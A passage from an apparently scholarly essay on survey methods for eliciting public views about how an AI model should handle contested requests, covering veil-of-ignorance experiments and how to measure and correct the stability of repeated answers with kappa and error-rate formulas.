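The 2021 paper applied the method to a position that people actually held, their age. Its two studies, with 414 and 1,276 Americans, described a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whichever of them the doctor saved would live to 80. Older participants tended to oppose giving the ventilator to the younger patient, but those who first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient tended to favour it. Participants still knew their own age, but the veil seems to have removed its effect on their answers.

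Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) object in *Moral Decision Making* that the 2019 experiments told people to be selfish and gave them odds that made saving more lives the selfish choice. They prefer a veil with an even chance of being a passenger or a pedestrian, however many pedestrians there are. Neither option is then better for a selfish person, but participants still favoured saving the larger number, which suggests that they cared about more than their own survival. But an even chance of each role is an odd kind of impartiality, because it gives the one passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together.

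### The worst off or the average

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil. Rawls expected them to follow maximin, which makes the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi thought that anyone with an equal chance of being in every position would choose the highest average. The harvesting game seems to support Rawls. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, however, Greene, Huang and Bazerman interpret their own experiments as support for consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results.

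These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the footbridge dilemma, somebody dies whatever happens, so the worst position is equally bad under both options and maximin gives no reason to prefer either; only the number of deaths differs. In the harvesting game, the assistant can help the worst off, but doing so makes the total smaller. Participants in that game had only two principles to choose from, though. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments on distributing wealth in which people supported a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone and as much as possible above it.

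In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) designed a case in which the two rules lead to different choices, and revealed it step by step. A self-driving car with one passenger can't stop for three pedestrians. It can protect the passenger and one pedestrian, leaving the other two with a 1% chance of survival each. It can save all three pedestrians and leave the passenger with a 1% chance. Or it can spread the risk, so that one pedestrian has a 90% chance and the other three people have between 38% and 42%. Saving the three pedestrians gives 2.98 expected survivors. Spreading the risk gives 2.08, but everyone has at least a 38% chance.

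In the first study, 239 Italians made the choice three times. The first time, they saw the survival chances without knowing which belonged to whom, roughly as behind Rawls's thick veil. The second time, they saw the chances for each role, as behind Harsanyi's thin veil. The third time, they also knew their own role.

| What participants knew | Protect the passenger | Save the most people | Spread the risk |
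|---|---|---|---|
| The chances only | 4% | 64% | 33% |
| The chances for each role | 6% | 52% | 42% |
| They were the passenger | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| They were a pedestrian at risk | 5% | 72% | 23% |

Bruno and colleagues expected more support for spreading the risk behind the thick veil but found less. However, everyone saw the thick veil first, so the change may have come from facing the same numbers a second time. In a follow-up with 76 people, the researchers varied the order, and the difference between the veils (51% and 57% chose to spread the risk) was no longer significant. With so few people, the follow-up could have missed a real difference. The researchers also recruited these volunteers differently, so the two studies' percentages are hard to compare.

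Learning one's role had a much clearer effect, which the follow-up confirmed. In the first study, 52% of participants wanted to save the most people just before they learned their role, but only 28% of those who became passengers still did afterward. Unless the future passengers already differed from the others, about a quarter of them must have dropped the rule within minutes. In the harvesting game, most people who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil kept it, but they were giving up some imaginary trees rather than their imaginary lives.

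### How well people imagine other positions

Even an imaginary position can strongly influence judgements. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) showed sketches of unavoidable accidents to 1,390 people in Germany across four experiments. Each person judged them as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, with at most fifteen seconds per sketch. Those judging as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those judging as passengers were the least.

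As the number of lives on one side grew from one to ten, people in all three positions moved towards saving the larger group. In the two experiments with younger participants, many of them recruited on a university campus, the gap between passengers and pedestrians shrank by half or more, judging by the reported effect sizes. It hardly shrank in the two experiments with an older online panel. High stakes may therefore narrow the gap much more in some groups of participants than in others.

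A veil also requires people to know what each position is like. This was easy in the harvesting game, because every player wanted trees. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, studied a harder case, in which AI decides welfare claims faster but wrongly refuses more of them. Participants rated combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some claimants and non-claimants answered for themselves, while others answered as they thought the other group would. In an American sample of 987 people, claimants' ratings averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants'. Non-claimants who answered as claimants overestimated claimants' ratings by 6.4 points. This error was about as large as the real difference between the groups, so imagining a claimant's life had not brought them noticeably closer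 to claimants' views.

In a British sample of 1,462, people earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 4.2 points, and Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made guesses more accurate. Claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly in Britain, though in the American sample their guesses had been nearly 5 points too low. These errors are small on a 100-point scale, but they suggest that a comfortable homeowner behind the veil could be perfectly impartial between himself and Dana and still misjudge what a month in a shelter would be like for her. A researcher can reduce this risk by asking tenants and landlords to rate each outcome and giving every respondent those ratings.

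### Dana's case behind the veil

Suppose the researcher has done this for Dana, for the retired couple who own her flat and for a neighbour who would like her to stay. People who have been in each position have rated the outcomes from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented). With full help, Dana can delay the eviction for as long as the law allows. With a warning about her chances and her growing debt, she negotiates and leaves earlier.

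| Reply | Tenant | Landlord | Neighbour | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Help with a warning | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

A respondent who has an equal chance of each role and wants the highest average score will choose full help, which averages 5, compared with 4.5 for the warning. A respondent who wants to protect whoever does worst will choose the warning, because its lowest score is 4, compared with 2 for full help.

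But "an equal chance" can mean two things, as it did in the dispute about passengers and pedestrians. The landlord is a couple, so if the respondent has an equal chance of being each of the four people, her probability of being Dana is one quarter, one of the landlords one half, and the neighbour one quarter. Full help is then worth 8 × ¼ + 2 × ½ + 5 × ¼ = 4.25, and the warning is worth 5 × ¼ + 4 × ½ + 4.5 × ¼ = 4.375. The warning now has the higher average too, though nothing about the case has changed. The worst-off rule gives the same answer under either set of odds, because it depends only on how bad each position is.

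The researcher therefore has to state the odds in the same words in every survey session and justify them. If the landlord were a company with 3,000 flats, it would be very unclear how many people to count.

Choosing the warning doesn't show that somebody follows the worst-off rule, either. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's conclusion to playing safe, and a person can play safe without going as far as he did. Suppose a respondent thinks that rising from 2 to 4 is worth as much as rising from 4 to 8. With equal chances of each role, she compares the products of the scores, which are 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 for full help and 5 × 4 × 4.5 = 90 for the warning. She chooses the warning, but would switch to full help if Dana's score under it rose from 8 to 10, which would make the product 100. A strict follower of the worst-off rule would not switch however high that score went.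 Asking the question with several scores for Dana would help to distinguish the two kinds of respondent.

After the choice, the computer might tell a respondent who chose full help that she is one of the landlords, and ask her again. It should give other respondents positions that benefit from the rule they chose, and ask them again too. If many of them also change their answers, with no selfish reason to, some of the switching among the landlords is probably inconsistency.

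### What a hidden role leaves in view

People often disagree about contested requests for reasons that have little to do with their own role in the situation. Suppose a comedian asks an AI assistant for jokes about the founder of the religion she grew up in. A devout man chooses a rule for the assistant without knowing whether he will be the comedian, a believer in the audience or the owner of the club. He chooses refusal because he thinks blasphemy is wrong whoever commits it. The computer then assigns him the role of the comedian, and he chooses refusal again. He passes the test of reflective endorsement because of his belief about blasphemy, and hiding his role made no difference to his choice.

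Ratings like those in Dana's case wouldn't solve this problem. He may believe that the jokes would harm the comedian more than anyone, and give her a 1 where an atheist would give her an 8. In the harvesting game, by contrast, everybody agreed that more trees were better. Weidinger and colleagues found that political orientation explained at most 2.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil in study 1, and suggest that a veil may help people with different political beliefs to agree. This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because few people have political convictions about who should get help in a harvesting game.

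Rawls's own veil would also have hidden the man's religious convictions (*Conflicting demands on a modern healthcare service*) and even his psychological dispositions (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023, *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*). A survey could imitate this by telling the devout man that he is equally likely to turn out devout, indifferent or hostile to religion. But he would still answer as a believer. If he thinks the atheist he might become would be mistaken, he may well want a rule that restrains that atheist.

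A better reply is to use the veil to find out how much of a disagreement comes from self-interest, without claiming that it produces moral agreement. In Dana's case, the researcher can compare the people who knew their role with those who didn't. If people in the tenant's role mostly choose full help and people in the landlord's role mostly choose refusal, while people behind the veil largely agree, the roles were causing much of the conflict. If people behind the veil are just as divided, the researcher will learn more by giving respondents information and opposing arguments. I expect the second result in the comedian's case.

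This reply has a limit, because respondents also have positions in real life. The bonus in the harvesting game depended only on the field a player received, so a player who didn't know his field didn't know his interests. A real landlord who answers a survey for OpenAI or Anthropic still owns his two flats. If he expects the company to act on the results, he has a reason to favour landlords whichever role the survey assigns him. It is therefore worth asking respondents at the end whether they rent or let property, and checking whether the answers of real tenants and real landlords differ any less behind the veil.

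## Planning repeat questions and calculating stability

Suppose a researcher can afford 1,000 answers to the question about Dana's eviction. She could ask 1,000 people once each, or ask the same 100 people on ten different days. If she only wants to know what share of the public thinks the assistant should help, she should ask 1,000 people.

This is because answers vary in two ways. People differ from each other (the between-person variance), and one person may answer differently on different days (the within-person variance). If someone answers "help" with probability p on any given day, her own within-person variance is p(1 − p). That is zero if she never changes her answer and 0.25 if she might as well toss a coin. The researcher averages it over everyone. When N people each answer k times, the variance of the estimated share is

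(between-person variance + within-person variance / k) / N

Extra answers from the same people reduce only the second term, while extra people reduce both. The square root of this variance is the standard error, which shows how far the estimate will typically fall from the true share. In the invented example below, both variances are 0.12. (They add up to 0.24, as they must when 60% of answers are "help", because 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.)

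| How to spend 1,000 answers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people, once each | 1.5 points |
| 500 people, twice each | 1.9 points |
| 100 people, ten times each | 3.6 points |

The comparison assumes that the researcher pays only for answers. If finding each new respondent costs four times as much as an answer, asking everyone twice is the cheapest way to reach a given precision in this example. Even then, a different version of Dana's story would work just as well for the second question, and would also show how much the details matter.

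Asking each person once therefore gives the best estimate of the share, but it can't show whether anyone would repeat their answer. A sensible compromise is to run one large wave and then retest a random subsample. If a study can collect 1,000 answers, 800 people could answer once and 200 of them could answer again later. The standard error of the share rises only to 1.7 points. If 76% of the 200 repeat their answer, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 70% to 82%.

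This design can't show how instability is spread across people. Agreement of 76% would arise if everyone had the same modest chance of slipping, or if 52% of people never changed their answer and the other 48% answered at random. A researcher who needs to distinguish these cases can add a panel of perhaps fifty people who each answer ten times, because those answering at random would mostly end up near an even split. Two waves are also too few to distinguish a slip from a change of mind, which takes at least three.

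Some studies don't need a retest. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) describe two of the repeated kidney allocation experiments. They consider a single session adequate if 80–90% stability is good enough or respondents are likely to find the answer very clear. They recommend repeating difficult questions with grave consequences. By that standard, a retest is probably unnecessary for a question about how an assistant should phrase a birthday joke, but a question about evictions needs one.

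### Choosing the questions and the schedule

The repeated questions should include some easy ones. Boerstler and colleagues showed participants 60 pairs of patients in each session, including six that were repeated in every session. They chose three of the six to be nearly unanimous and three to divide people. It was hard to predict which pairs would divide people, and in the first study only one of the three did so by the researchers' own standard. For a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested a larger pool of pairs in a pilot before choosing six. In their easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest the features split four to four.

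One easy item might have Dana ask for a polite letter requesting more time to pay, and another might have her ask for a forged bank statement. Someone who changes their answer when these items are repeated is probably not reading them. The contested items should come from a pilot that also asks how close people found each choice, because people can disagree with each other about a question even when each of them is sure of their answer.

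The number of repeats depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Two answers per person to the same question are enough to calculate agreement across a group. Estimating how often one person would give a particular answer takes many more, and even ten give only a rough estimate. A person who would answer "help" 80% of the time could easily give anything from six to ten "help" answers out of ten.

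There seems to be no standard interval between repeats. Boerstler and colleagues held ten sessions on weekdays over two weeks. Keswani and colleagues held up to five sessions, with up to three days between them, and showed each repeated pair twice per session. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) mostly study political surveys in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. (A conjoint experiment is a choice experiment that varies several features at once.) They recommend repeating the first question at the end of the same survey, a few minutes later, though they waited a week in some of their studies.

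These intervals measure different things. Little can happen to a respondent in five minutes, so a changed answer probably reflects a mistake, two options that seemed almost equally good, or the lack of any view. Over two weeks, her mood may change, she may read about an eviction, or she may reconsider. Both intervals are worth using with the same people. If 80% repeat their answer after five minutes and only 72% after two weeks (invented figures), changes between the sessions may explain the 8-point difference. Memory could also produce this gap by making people look more consistent after five minutes than they are.

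In a veil-of-ignorance study, the researcher should draw respondents' positions only at the end of the last session. A respondent who learns on Monday that she is the landlord may still think like a landlord when she answers again on Thursday.

### Disguising the repeats

People who recognise a question may repeat their old answer to look consistent. To prevent this, Boerstler and colleagues randomly switched which patient appeared on the left and shuffled the order of the patients' features. Clayton and colleagues place four other choices between the first question and its repeat, and swap the two options in the repeat.

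Clayton and colleagues report that none of their 9,472 respondents mentioned noticing the repetition. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their supplement describes only 134 people who could comment in their own words, and the prompt asked about their reasoning and any second thoughts, not about repetition. A tenant about to move into a shelter is also much easier to remember than two political candidates described in a table.

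In Dana's case, the researcher can reverse the order of the replies, move the sentence about the retired couple, and place the story among several others. She shouldn't reword the story, because the new wording could change people's answers. If she suspects that people remember the story, she can change Dana's name for a random half of the retested group. Lower agreement in that half would suggest that memory is raising agreement in the other half.

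Reversing the order of the replies also changes how consistent careless respondents appear. Someone who always clicks on the left will choose the same reply every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. Clayton and colleagues compared reversed and unreversed repeats in three surveys and found only a small difference in agreement, so such respondents were probably rare in those surveys.

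### Checking attention and handling dropout

Boerstler and colleagues included two checks in each session where the transplant would shorten one patient's life. They discarded the whole session if a participant gave that patient the kidney. Their second study also asked people to confirm each choice, and people went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases. Misclicks that people noticed were therefore too rare to explain much of the instability.

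A check for Dana's survey could ask who owns her flat, but it should not use the repeated questions. If the researcher excludes people for contradicting themselves on the contested items, the remaining sample will look stable even if people's preferences are not. Exclusions based on response time also need care. Boerstler and colleagues dropped answers that took more than three standard deviations longer than average, but people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. The exclusion may therefore have made participants look slightly more stable than they were. It is best to report the results with and without any exclusions.

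People who pass a check can still answer inconsistently. In one of Clayton and colleagues' surveys, 81% of those who passed repeated their choices between waves, compared with 69% of those who failed.

Many participants don't return for later sessions. Keswani and colleagues started their surveys about kidneys with 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions and 132 in all five. At that rate, a researcher who wants 200 people to complete three sessions has to start with about 700. People who keep returning may well be more patient or more interested than those who don't, and their answers may be more stable.

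The researcher can compare the first answers of people who returned with those of people who left. If tenants left more often, she can give the remaining tenants more weight. Weighting corrects only for differences she has measured, so she should also calculate how much the missing people could change the result. Suppose she invites 200 people back, 150 return and 114 of them repeat their answer, which is 76% (again, these figures are invented). If all 50 missing people had repeated theirs, agreement would have been 82%. If they had answered at random, it would have been about 70%. If they had all switched, it would have been 57%, though this is hard to believe.

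### Response stability

Response stability is the share of a person's answers that match their most common one, so someone who answers "help" eight times out of ten scores 0.8. With two possible answers, the minimum score is 0.5, but people who guess at random score higher on average. Over ten random answers, one option will usually come up somewhat more often by chance. Over two, the answers match half the time, which scores 1, and differ half the time, which scores 0.5, so the average is 0.75.

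| Number of answers | Average score from pure guessing |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.59 |

A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence of stability after two or three answers and stronger evidence after twenty. Dropout can distort comparisons for the same reason. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people who completed three sessions saw each repeated pair six times, while those who completed five saw it ten times. If both groups had guessed, the three-session group would have looked slightly more stable.

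Counting matching pairs of answers avoids this problem. Ten answers form 45 pairs. If eight are "help" and two are "refuse", 28 pairs match on "help" and one matches on "refuse". That makes 29 matching pairs out of 45, or 64%. A person who guesses between two replies scores 50% on average, however many times she answers.

Neither score accounts for the order of the answers. A woman who answers "help" for five sessions and "refuse" for the next five gets the same score as a man who alternates between the two answers, although she seems to have changed her mind. The researcher should keep the full sequence of answers.

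The measure also treats every switch alike, so when all four replies are on offer, moving from "help" to "help with a warning" counts as much as moving from "help" to "refuse". It makes sense to report a second figure that only distinguishes drafting the document from declining to draft it. If respondents can also say "I can't decide", the researcher should count that as a separate answer, since a person who chooses it every time is being consistent.

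### Repeat agreement and kappa

In the next example, which is also invented, 100 people say twice whether the assistant should help Dana.

| | Second answer: help | Second answer: refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer: help | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| First answer: refuse | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Repeat agreement is (48 + 28)/100, or 0.76. Some of these matches would occur even if nobody's second answer had anything to do with their first. With 60% choosing "help" each time, two unrelated answers would both be "help" 36% of the time and both be "refuse" 16% of the time, so they would match 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far the actual agreement gets from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

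kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means that agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means that everyone repeated their answer.

Kappa can be very low when almost everyone agrees. Suppose that 95 of the 100 people choose "refuse" when Dana wants a forged bank statement, and that four people switch in each direction. Agreement is 0.92, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.16. Most people are stable on this question, but kappa is low because so few choose "help", and four of the five who chose it the first time switched. Comparing kappas between an easy question and a contested one is therefore risky, and a report should give the raw agreement as well.

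The retest also provides the variances needed to plan a larger study. Half the share of people whose answers differ estimates the within-person variance, which here is 0.24/2 = 0.12. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which leaves 0.12 between people. *The Twelfth Morris Hansen Lecture Simple Response Variance Then and Now* describes the index of inconsistency, which statisticians have used at the U.S. Census Bureau. It divides the within-person variance by the total, giving 0.5 in this example. When the overall split is the same in both waves, the index equals one minus kappa.

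### When people switch and the total stays the same

In the table, 24 of the 100 people changed their answer, but support for helping was 60% both times, so public opinion would look perfectly stable if only the totals were reported.

If 20 people had switched from "help" to "refuse" and only four the other way, agreement would still be 0.76, but support would have fallen from 60% to 44%. Researchers therefore have to compare how many people switched in each direction, as well as measuring agreement. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur about once in 650 times. The U.S. Census Bureau (1998) lists separate measures for these changes in a report on reinterviews with teachers and school staff. The gross difference rate is the share of people whose answers differ (24% in both cases), and the net difference rate is the change in overall support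 (zero in the earlier case and 16 points here).

People changing their answers has little effect on a large sample's total if the switches cancel out. In one of the kidney pairs used by Boerstler and colleagues, patient A received 52.9% of all answers. They argue that people's instability makes it hard to be certain that A was the preferred choice. But I calculate roughly that instability adds about one percentage point to the standard error, because each person judged the pair many times. Having only 52 participants adds about five, so the small sample is the more serious problem.

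A stable total may be enough for a company that needs one rule for all users and wants to know whether another survey would give the same result. Boerstler and colleagues point out that it isn't enough for an assistant that adapts to each user. It also doesn't show that people hold the view, since totals could be just as stable if everyone were torn.

### Correcting for mistaken answers

If some answers are mistakes, asking each question only once gives a biased result as well as a noisy one, because random mistakes pull any share towards 50%. Suppose that 90% of people want the assistant to refuse and everyone clicks the wrong reply 10% of the time. More people will then switch by mistake from "refuse" to "help" than the other way, and the measured share for refusal will be 82%.

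Clayton and colleagues offer a correction for choices between two options. They assume that each person has a true preference and reports the opposite with probability t. Two answers to the same question match if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − t)² + t²

Solving for the error rate gives

t = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With the agreement of 0.76 from the table, t is (1 − √0.52)/2, or about 0.14. The observed share of "help" answers consists of people who prefer helping and report it correctly, plus people who prefer refusing and report it wrongly. Rearranging this gives

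corrected share = (observed share − t) / (1 − 2t) = (0.60 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.64

The correction raises support for helping from 60% to about 64%. It also enlarges the estimated effect of any feature, because the researcher divides that effect by 1 − 2t. If a false claim about the heating reduced observed support by 20 points, the corrected reduction would be about 28 points.

Correcting for inconsistent answers can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose 70% of tenants and 66% of landlords favour helping, and 90% of tenants but only 65% of landlords give the same answer when asked again. The corrected shares are 72% for tenants and 79% for landlords. When Clayton and colleagues reran eight published political surveys with new respondents, the correction reversed about 5% of the differences between groups. They advise estimating the agreement between first and repeat answers separately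 for each group.

The correction needs only one extra question per respondent, and Clayton and colleagues also describe how to apply it to old surveys in which no question was repeated. They look at how often a person picks the same side in two questions that differ in seven features, then six, then five, and extend the trend to zero differences. In all eight surveys, this estimate came close to the agreement they measured directly, although a straight-line trend may not fit every survey as well.

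### When the correction misleads

The error formula assumes that everyone is about equally likely to make a mistake. In the earlier case, 52% of people never change their answer and 48% answer at random. Agreement is again 0.76, but the average error rate is 0.24, because people who answer at random are wrong half the time. If 60% of all answers are "help", 69% of the people with a settled view favour helping, but the standard correction gives 64%. The same two waves of answers fit both figures, and only further repeats can show which is closer to the truth.

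The person's preference must also be the only thing linking the two answers. If people remember what they chose, agreement is too high and the correction too small, and if some have really changed their minds, the opposite happens. The repeat used for the correction should therefore come a few minutes after the original, and the later waves should be used to measure stability over time.

Mistakes must also be unrelated to what people prefer. If people who want the AI to refuse answer carefully and people who want it to help don't, assuming a single error rate will give the wrong share of people with each preference.

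Clayton and colleagues treat the error rate as roughly the same for every question in a survey. To test this, they measured agreement on 48 pairs of news articles in two samples. Pairs with higher agreement in one sample did not reliably have higher agreement in the other (r = 0.23, p = 0.11). In the kidney experiments, however, people were much more consistent on easy pairs than on hard ones. The choice of items probably explains most of the difference between these results, because the kidney researchers deliberately included some very easy pairs. The news test also had only about 50 to 100 people per pair, so it could have missed differences of a few points. A survey on contested requests may well include both easy and hard stories, so it is safer to estimate agreement separately for each repeated story.

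The hardest assumption to defend is that everyone has one true preference and that any other answer is a mistake. Suppose every respondent is torn about Dana and answers "help" 60% of the time. Their answers will match 52% of the time, so the formula will give an error rate of 0.4 and a corrected share of 100%. That figure is correct as the share of people who lean towards helping, but a company that read it as unanimous support would be badly misled.

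Clayton and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that researchers should avoid the correction if people's preferences really fluctuate and people report them without error. They consider this unlikely in most surveys, partly because experiments show that people often violate standard theories of rational choice. But such violations don't rule out real fluctuation when someone finds two options almost equally good. *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a documentation page for software that applies the method, claims that the correction "reveals true preferences", which is too strong for questions on which many people are torn. Researchers should report both the observed and the corrected share.

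The formula also works poorly when agreement is close to 50%, because the researcher then divides by a number close to zero. If true agreement is 55% and 100 people take the retest, agreement in the sample will fall below 50% about 13% of the time, and the researcher will have to take the square root of a negative number. *Measured or Real?* (2026) found a similar problem in simulations of a related correction for correlations. When reliability was very low, more than 60% of the corrected correlations were larger than 1, which is impossible.

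At 76% agreement, the formula is much less sensitive to sampling error. With 200 people in the retest, uncertainty about agreement alone puts the corrected share between about 62% and 66%. To include the uncertainty in the share itself, the researcher can randomly resample respondents from the data, with replacement, and recalculate everything, repeating both steps about a thousand times. She should resample whole respondents rather than single answers because one person's answers are related.

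The method covers only choices between two options. To use it for Dana's four replies, the researcher would have to combine them into two groups or add a separate question. Clayton and colleagues expect ratings, rankings and choices among several options to produce more error, and recommend studying that error before using those formats.

### Comparing models from different sessions

A person can also change how she weighs the features of a case without changing her answer to any repeated question. For example, the risk of a shelter might matter most to her on Monday and honesty on Thursday, but on both days she chooses to help Dana in the version she sees twice. Model stability is meant to detect such changes.

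For each session, the researcher fits a separate model, such as the logit model, to one person's answers. Both models then predict that person's choices in a large set of cases, most of which she has never seen, and the researcher counts how often the predictions match. Keswani and colleagues use 10,000 random pairs of patients and adjust for chance as kappa does. As another invented example, suppose the two models make the same prediction for 82% of stories, and each predicts "help" for 70% of all the stories. Chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, so the score is (0.82 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.57.

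Even for a perfectly consistent person, the fitted models would not agree on 100% of predictions, because 60 answers are too few to determine exactly how she decides. Boerstler and colleagues therefore simulated a respondent who always followed the same rule. In the second study, this respondent gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependants, and then used further tie-breakers in a fixed order. They showed it the same pairs as the real participants and fitted models to its choices in the same way. Those models agreed on about 89% of predictions, compared with about 80% for real people.

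Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that participants changed their way of deciding between sessions, but random mistakes could also explain it. The simulated respondent made no mistakes, unlike the participants, and random mistakes make two fitted models differ even if the person's priorities stay the same. A fairer baseline would pool all of a person's answers, assign them at random to artificial sessions, and fit a model to each session. The artificial sessions would contain the person's usual mistakes but no change over time. If the models from the real sessions agree less often than the models from the artificial ones, the person's priorities have probably shifted.

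Keswani and colleagues found somewhat better evidence of change, because models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The relationship was weak, but mistakes made at a constant rate shouldn't produce it.

People with high response stability usually have high model stability too, but not always. Of the 404 participants in Keswani and colleagues' study, 104 were above the median on one measure and below it on the other. Some of them were probably just close to a median. But the measures can also differ because of which cases are repeated. People can change their answers to cases that are close calls for them even if their priorities are steady, and can keep giving the same answer to easy cases even if their priorities shift.

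With only sixteen versions of Dana's story, the researcher may not need models. Each respondent can see all sixteen in both sessions, and the researcher can compare the answers directly. Models become useful when there are hundreds of possible stories and each respondent can see only a few.

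## How much answers change when people are asked again

Suppose 76% of respondents give the same answer about Dana's eviction when asked again two weeks later. To judge whether that is high or low, a researcher needs results from similar studies. The closest published studies were about kidney patients, moral dilemmas, medical care and environmental policy, and respondents answered again after anywhere from a few minutes to two years.

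### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for their first kidney study and 82 for their second. In the first, the patients differed in how many decades of life they stood to gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank and how many serious crimes they had committed. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work after the transplant. The six repeated pairs came up once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second, so someone who attended all ten sessions of the second study judged each of them twenty times. Many people dropped out before then, and the results cover only the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least half of the questions.

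| Repeated pairs | Answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| First study, easy pairs | 99% or more | About 99% |
| First study, pairs meant to divide people | 92%, 92%, 59% | 95%, 94%, 90% |
| Second study, easy pairs | 99% or more | About 99% |
| Second study, pairs meant to divide people | 63%, 53%, 72% | 86%, 86%, 88% |

People repeated their answers to the easy pairs almost perfectly, so careless clicking can't explain much of the instability on the others.

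In the abstract of their October 2024 paper, Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial pairs 10–18% of the time. The paper's tables show a narrower range. On the four pairs that really divided people, the average share of answers that departed from a person's usual choice ran from 10.3% to 14.2%. The discussion section gives 10–15%. The tables are the best source for a benchmark.

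Individuals' answers varied much more than the averages did. On the contested pairs in the second study, some people split their answers evenly, while between 15 and 23 of the 52, depending on the pair, always chose the same patient. These counts are approximate because the table that reports them adds up to 55 people. Only 5 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Most other studies report repeat agreement, which is lower than response stability when both are calculated from the same answers. The published averages and standard deviations imply that a person's two answers to a contested pair matched about 80% of the time. Dana's 76% would be slightly below this.

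### Slow answers and close calls

Rushing doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers in the second study, because the changed answers were slower. On the pair that split people most evenly, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. The other two contested pairs showed smaller differences in the same direction. Leaving out quick answers didn't increase stability either. Across all six pairs, it was 93% when Boerstler and colleagues counted every answer and 92% when they counted only those that took at least nine seconds.

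The comparison of response times pools everyone's answers, so the difference may partly reflect slower people changing their answers more often, and not only people taking longer on the questions where they change their answers. People who took longer on average gave slightly less stable answers in the second study (a correlation of −0.16), but not in the first. Either way, the results don't suggest that haste was the main reason answers changed.

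In the second study, one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the contested pairs did, and its stability was 99%. Having many features differ at once therefore doesn't seem to have made people lose track.

Close calls explain more of the changes in people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and used the weights to give each patient a score. A pair was a close call for that person if the two patients had similar scores, whatever other people thought of it. On the contested pairs in the second study, people's answers were more stable when the gap between the patients' scores was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. The first study showed the same pattern.

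Boerstler and colleagues describe this as a link with perceived difficulty, but they calculated the difficulty rather than asking participants how hard they found each choice. The calculation is also slightly circular, because when a person gives different answers to the same pair, those answers push the fitted model towards scoring the two patients equally. This probably had only a small effect, since each repeated pair supplied at most 20 of a person's 600 answers. The study also didn't vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same, so something else could have caused both the close scores and the changed answers.

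Boerstler and colleagues point out that if close calls do cause instability, researchers face a trade-off. When one patient has every advantage, a respondent who gives that patient the kidney reveals nothing about how she weighs years of life against years of waiting. Researchers need close pairs to learn that, but her answers would be least dependable on those pairs.

It also means that a study's overall stability depends on its mix of questions. The 93% above is an average of three easy pairs and three contested ones. With only the contested pairs, the same people over the same two weeks would have averaged about 87%. A researcher comparing Dana's case with the kidney studies should therefore use only the contested pairs.

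### Agreeing with oneself and with other people

In the second study, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same participant agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 88.6% for models of the simulated respondent and 73.4% for models of two different people.

On these numbers, people agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with strangers, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. But the gap would probably have been wider if both comparisons had used single sessions. To compare a person with herself, the researchers fitted each model to one session of about 60 answers. To compare two people, they fitted each model to all of a person's answers, which could number 600. Models fitted to single sessions are imprecise, as the simulated respondent's 88.6% shows, so single-session models of different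 people would probably have agreed on less than 73.4% of pairs.

Agreement between a participant's own sessions averaged 79.6%, but it also varied widely between people, from 62.8% to 89.6%. The highest figure was about the same as the simulated respondent's average. Some people's priorities may therefore have hardly changed, while other people's answers on one day were a poor guide to their answers on the next.

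### Sacrificing one person to save five

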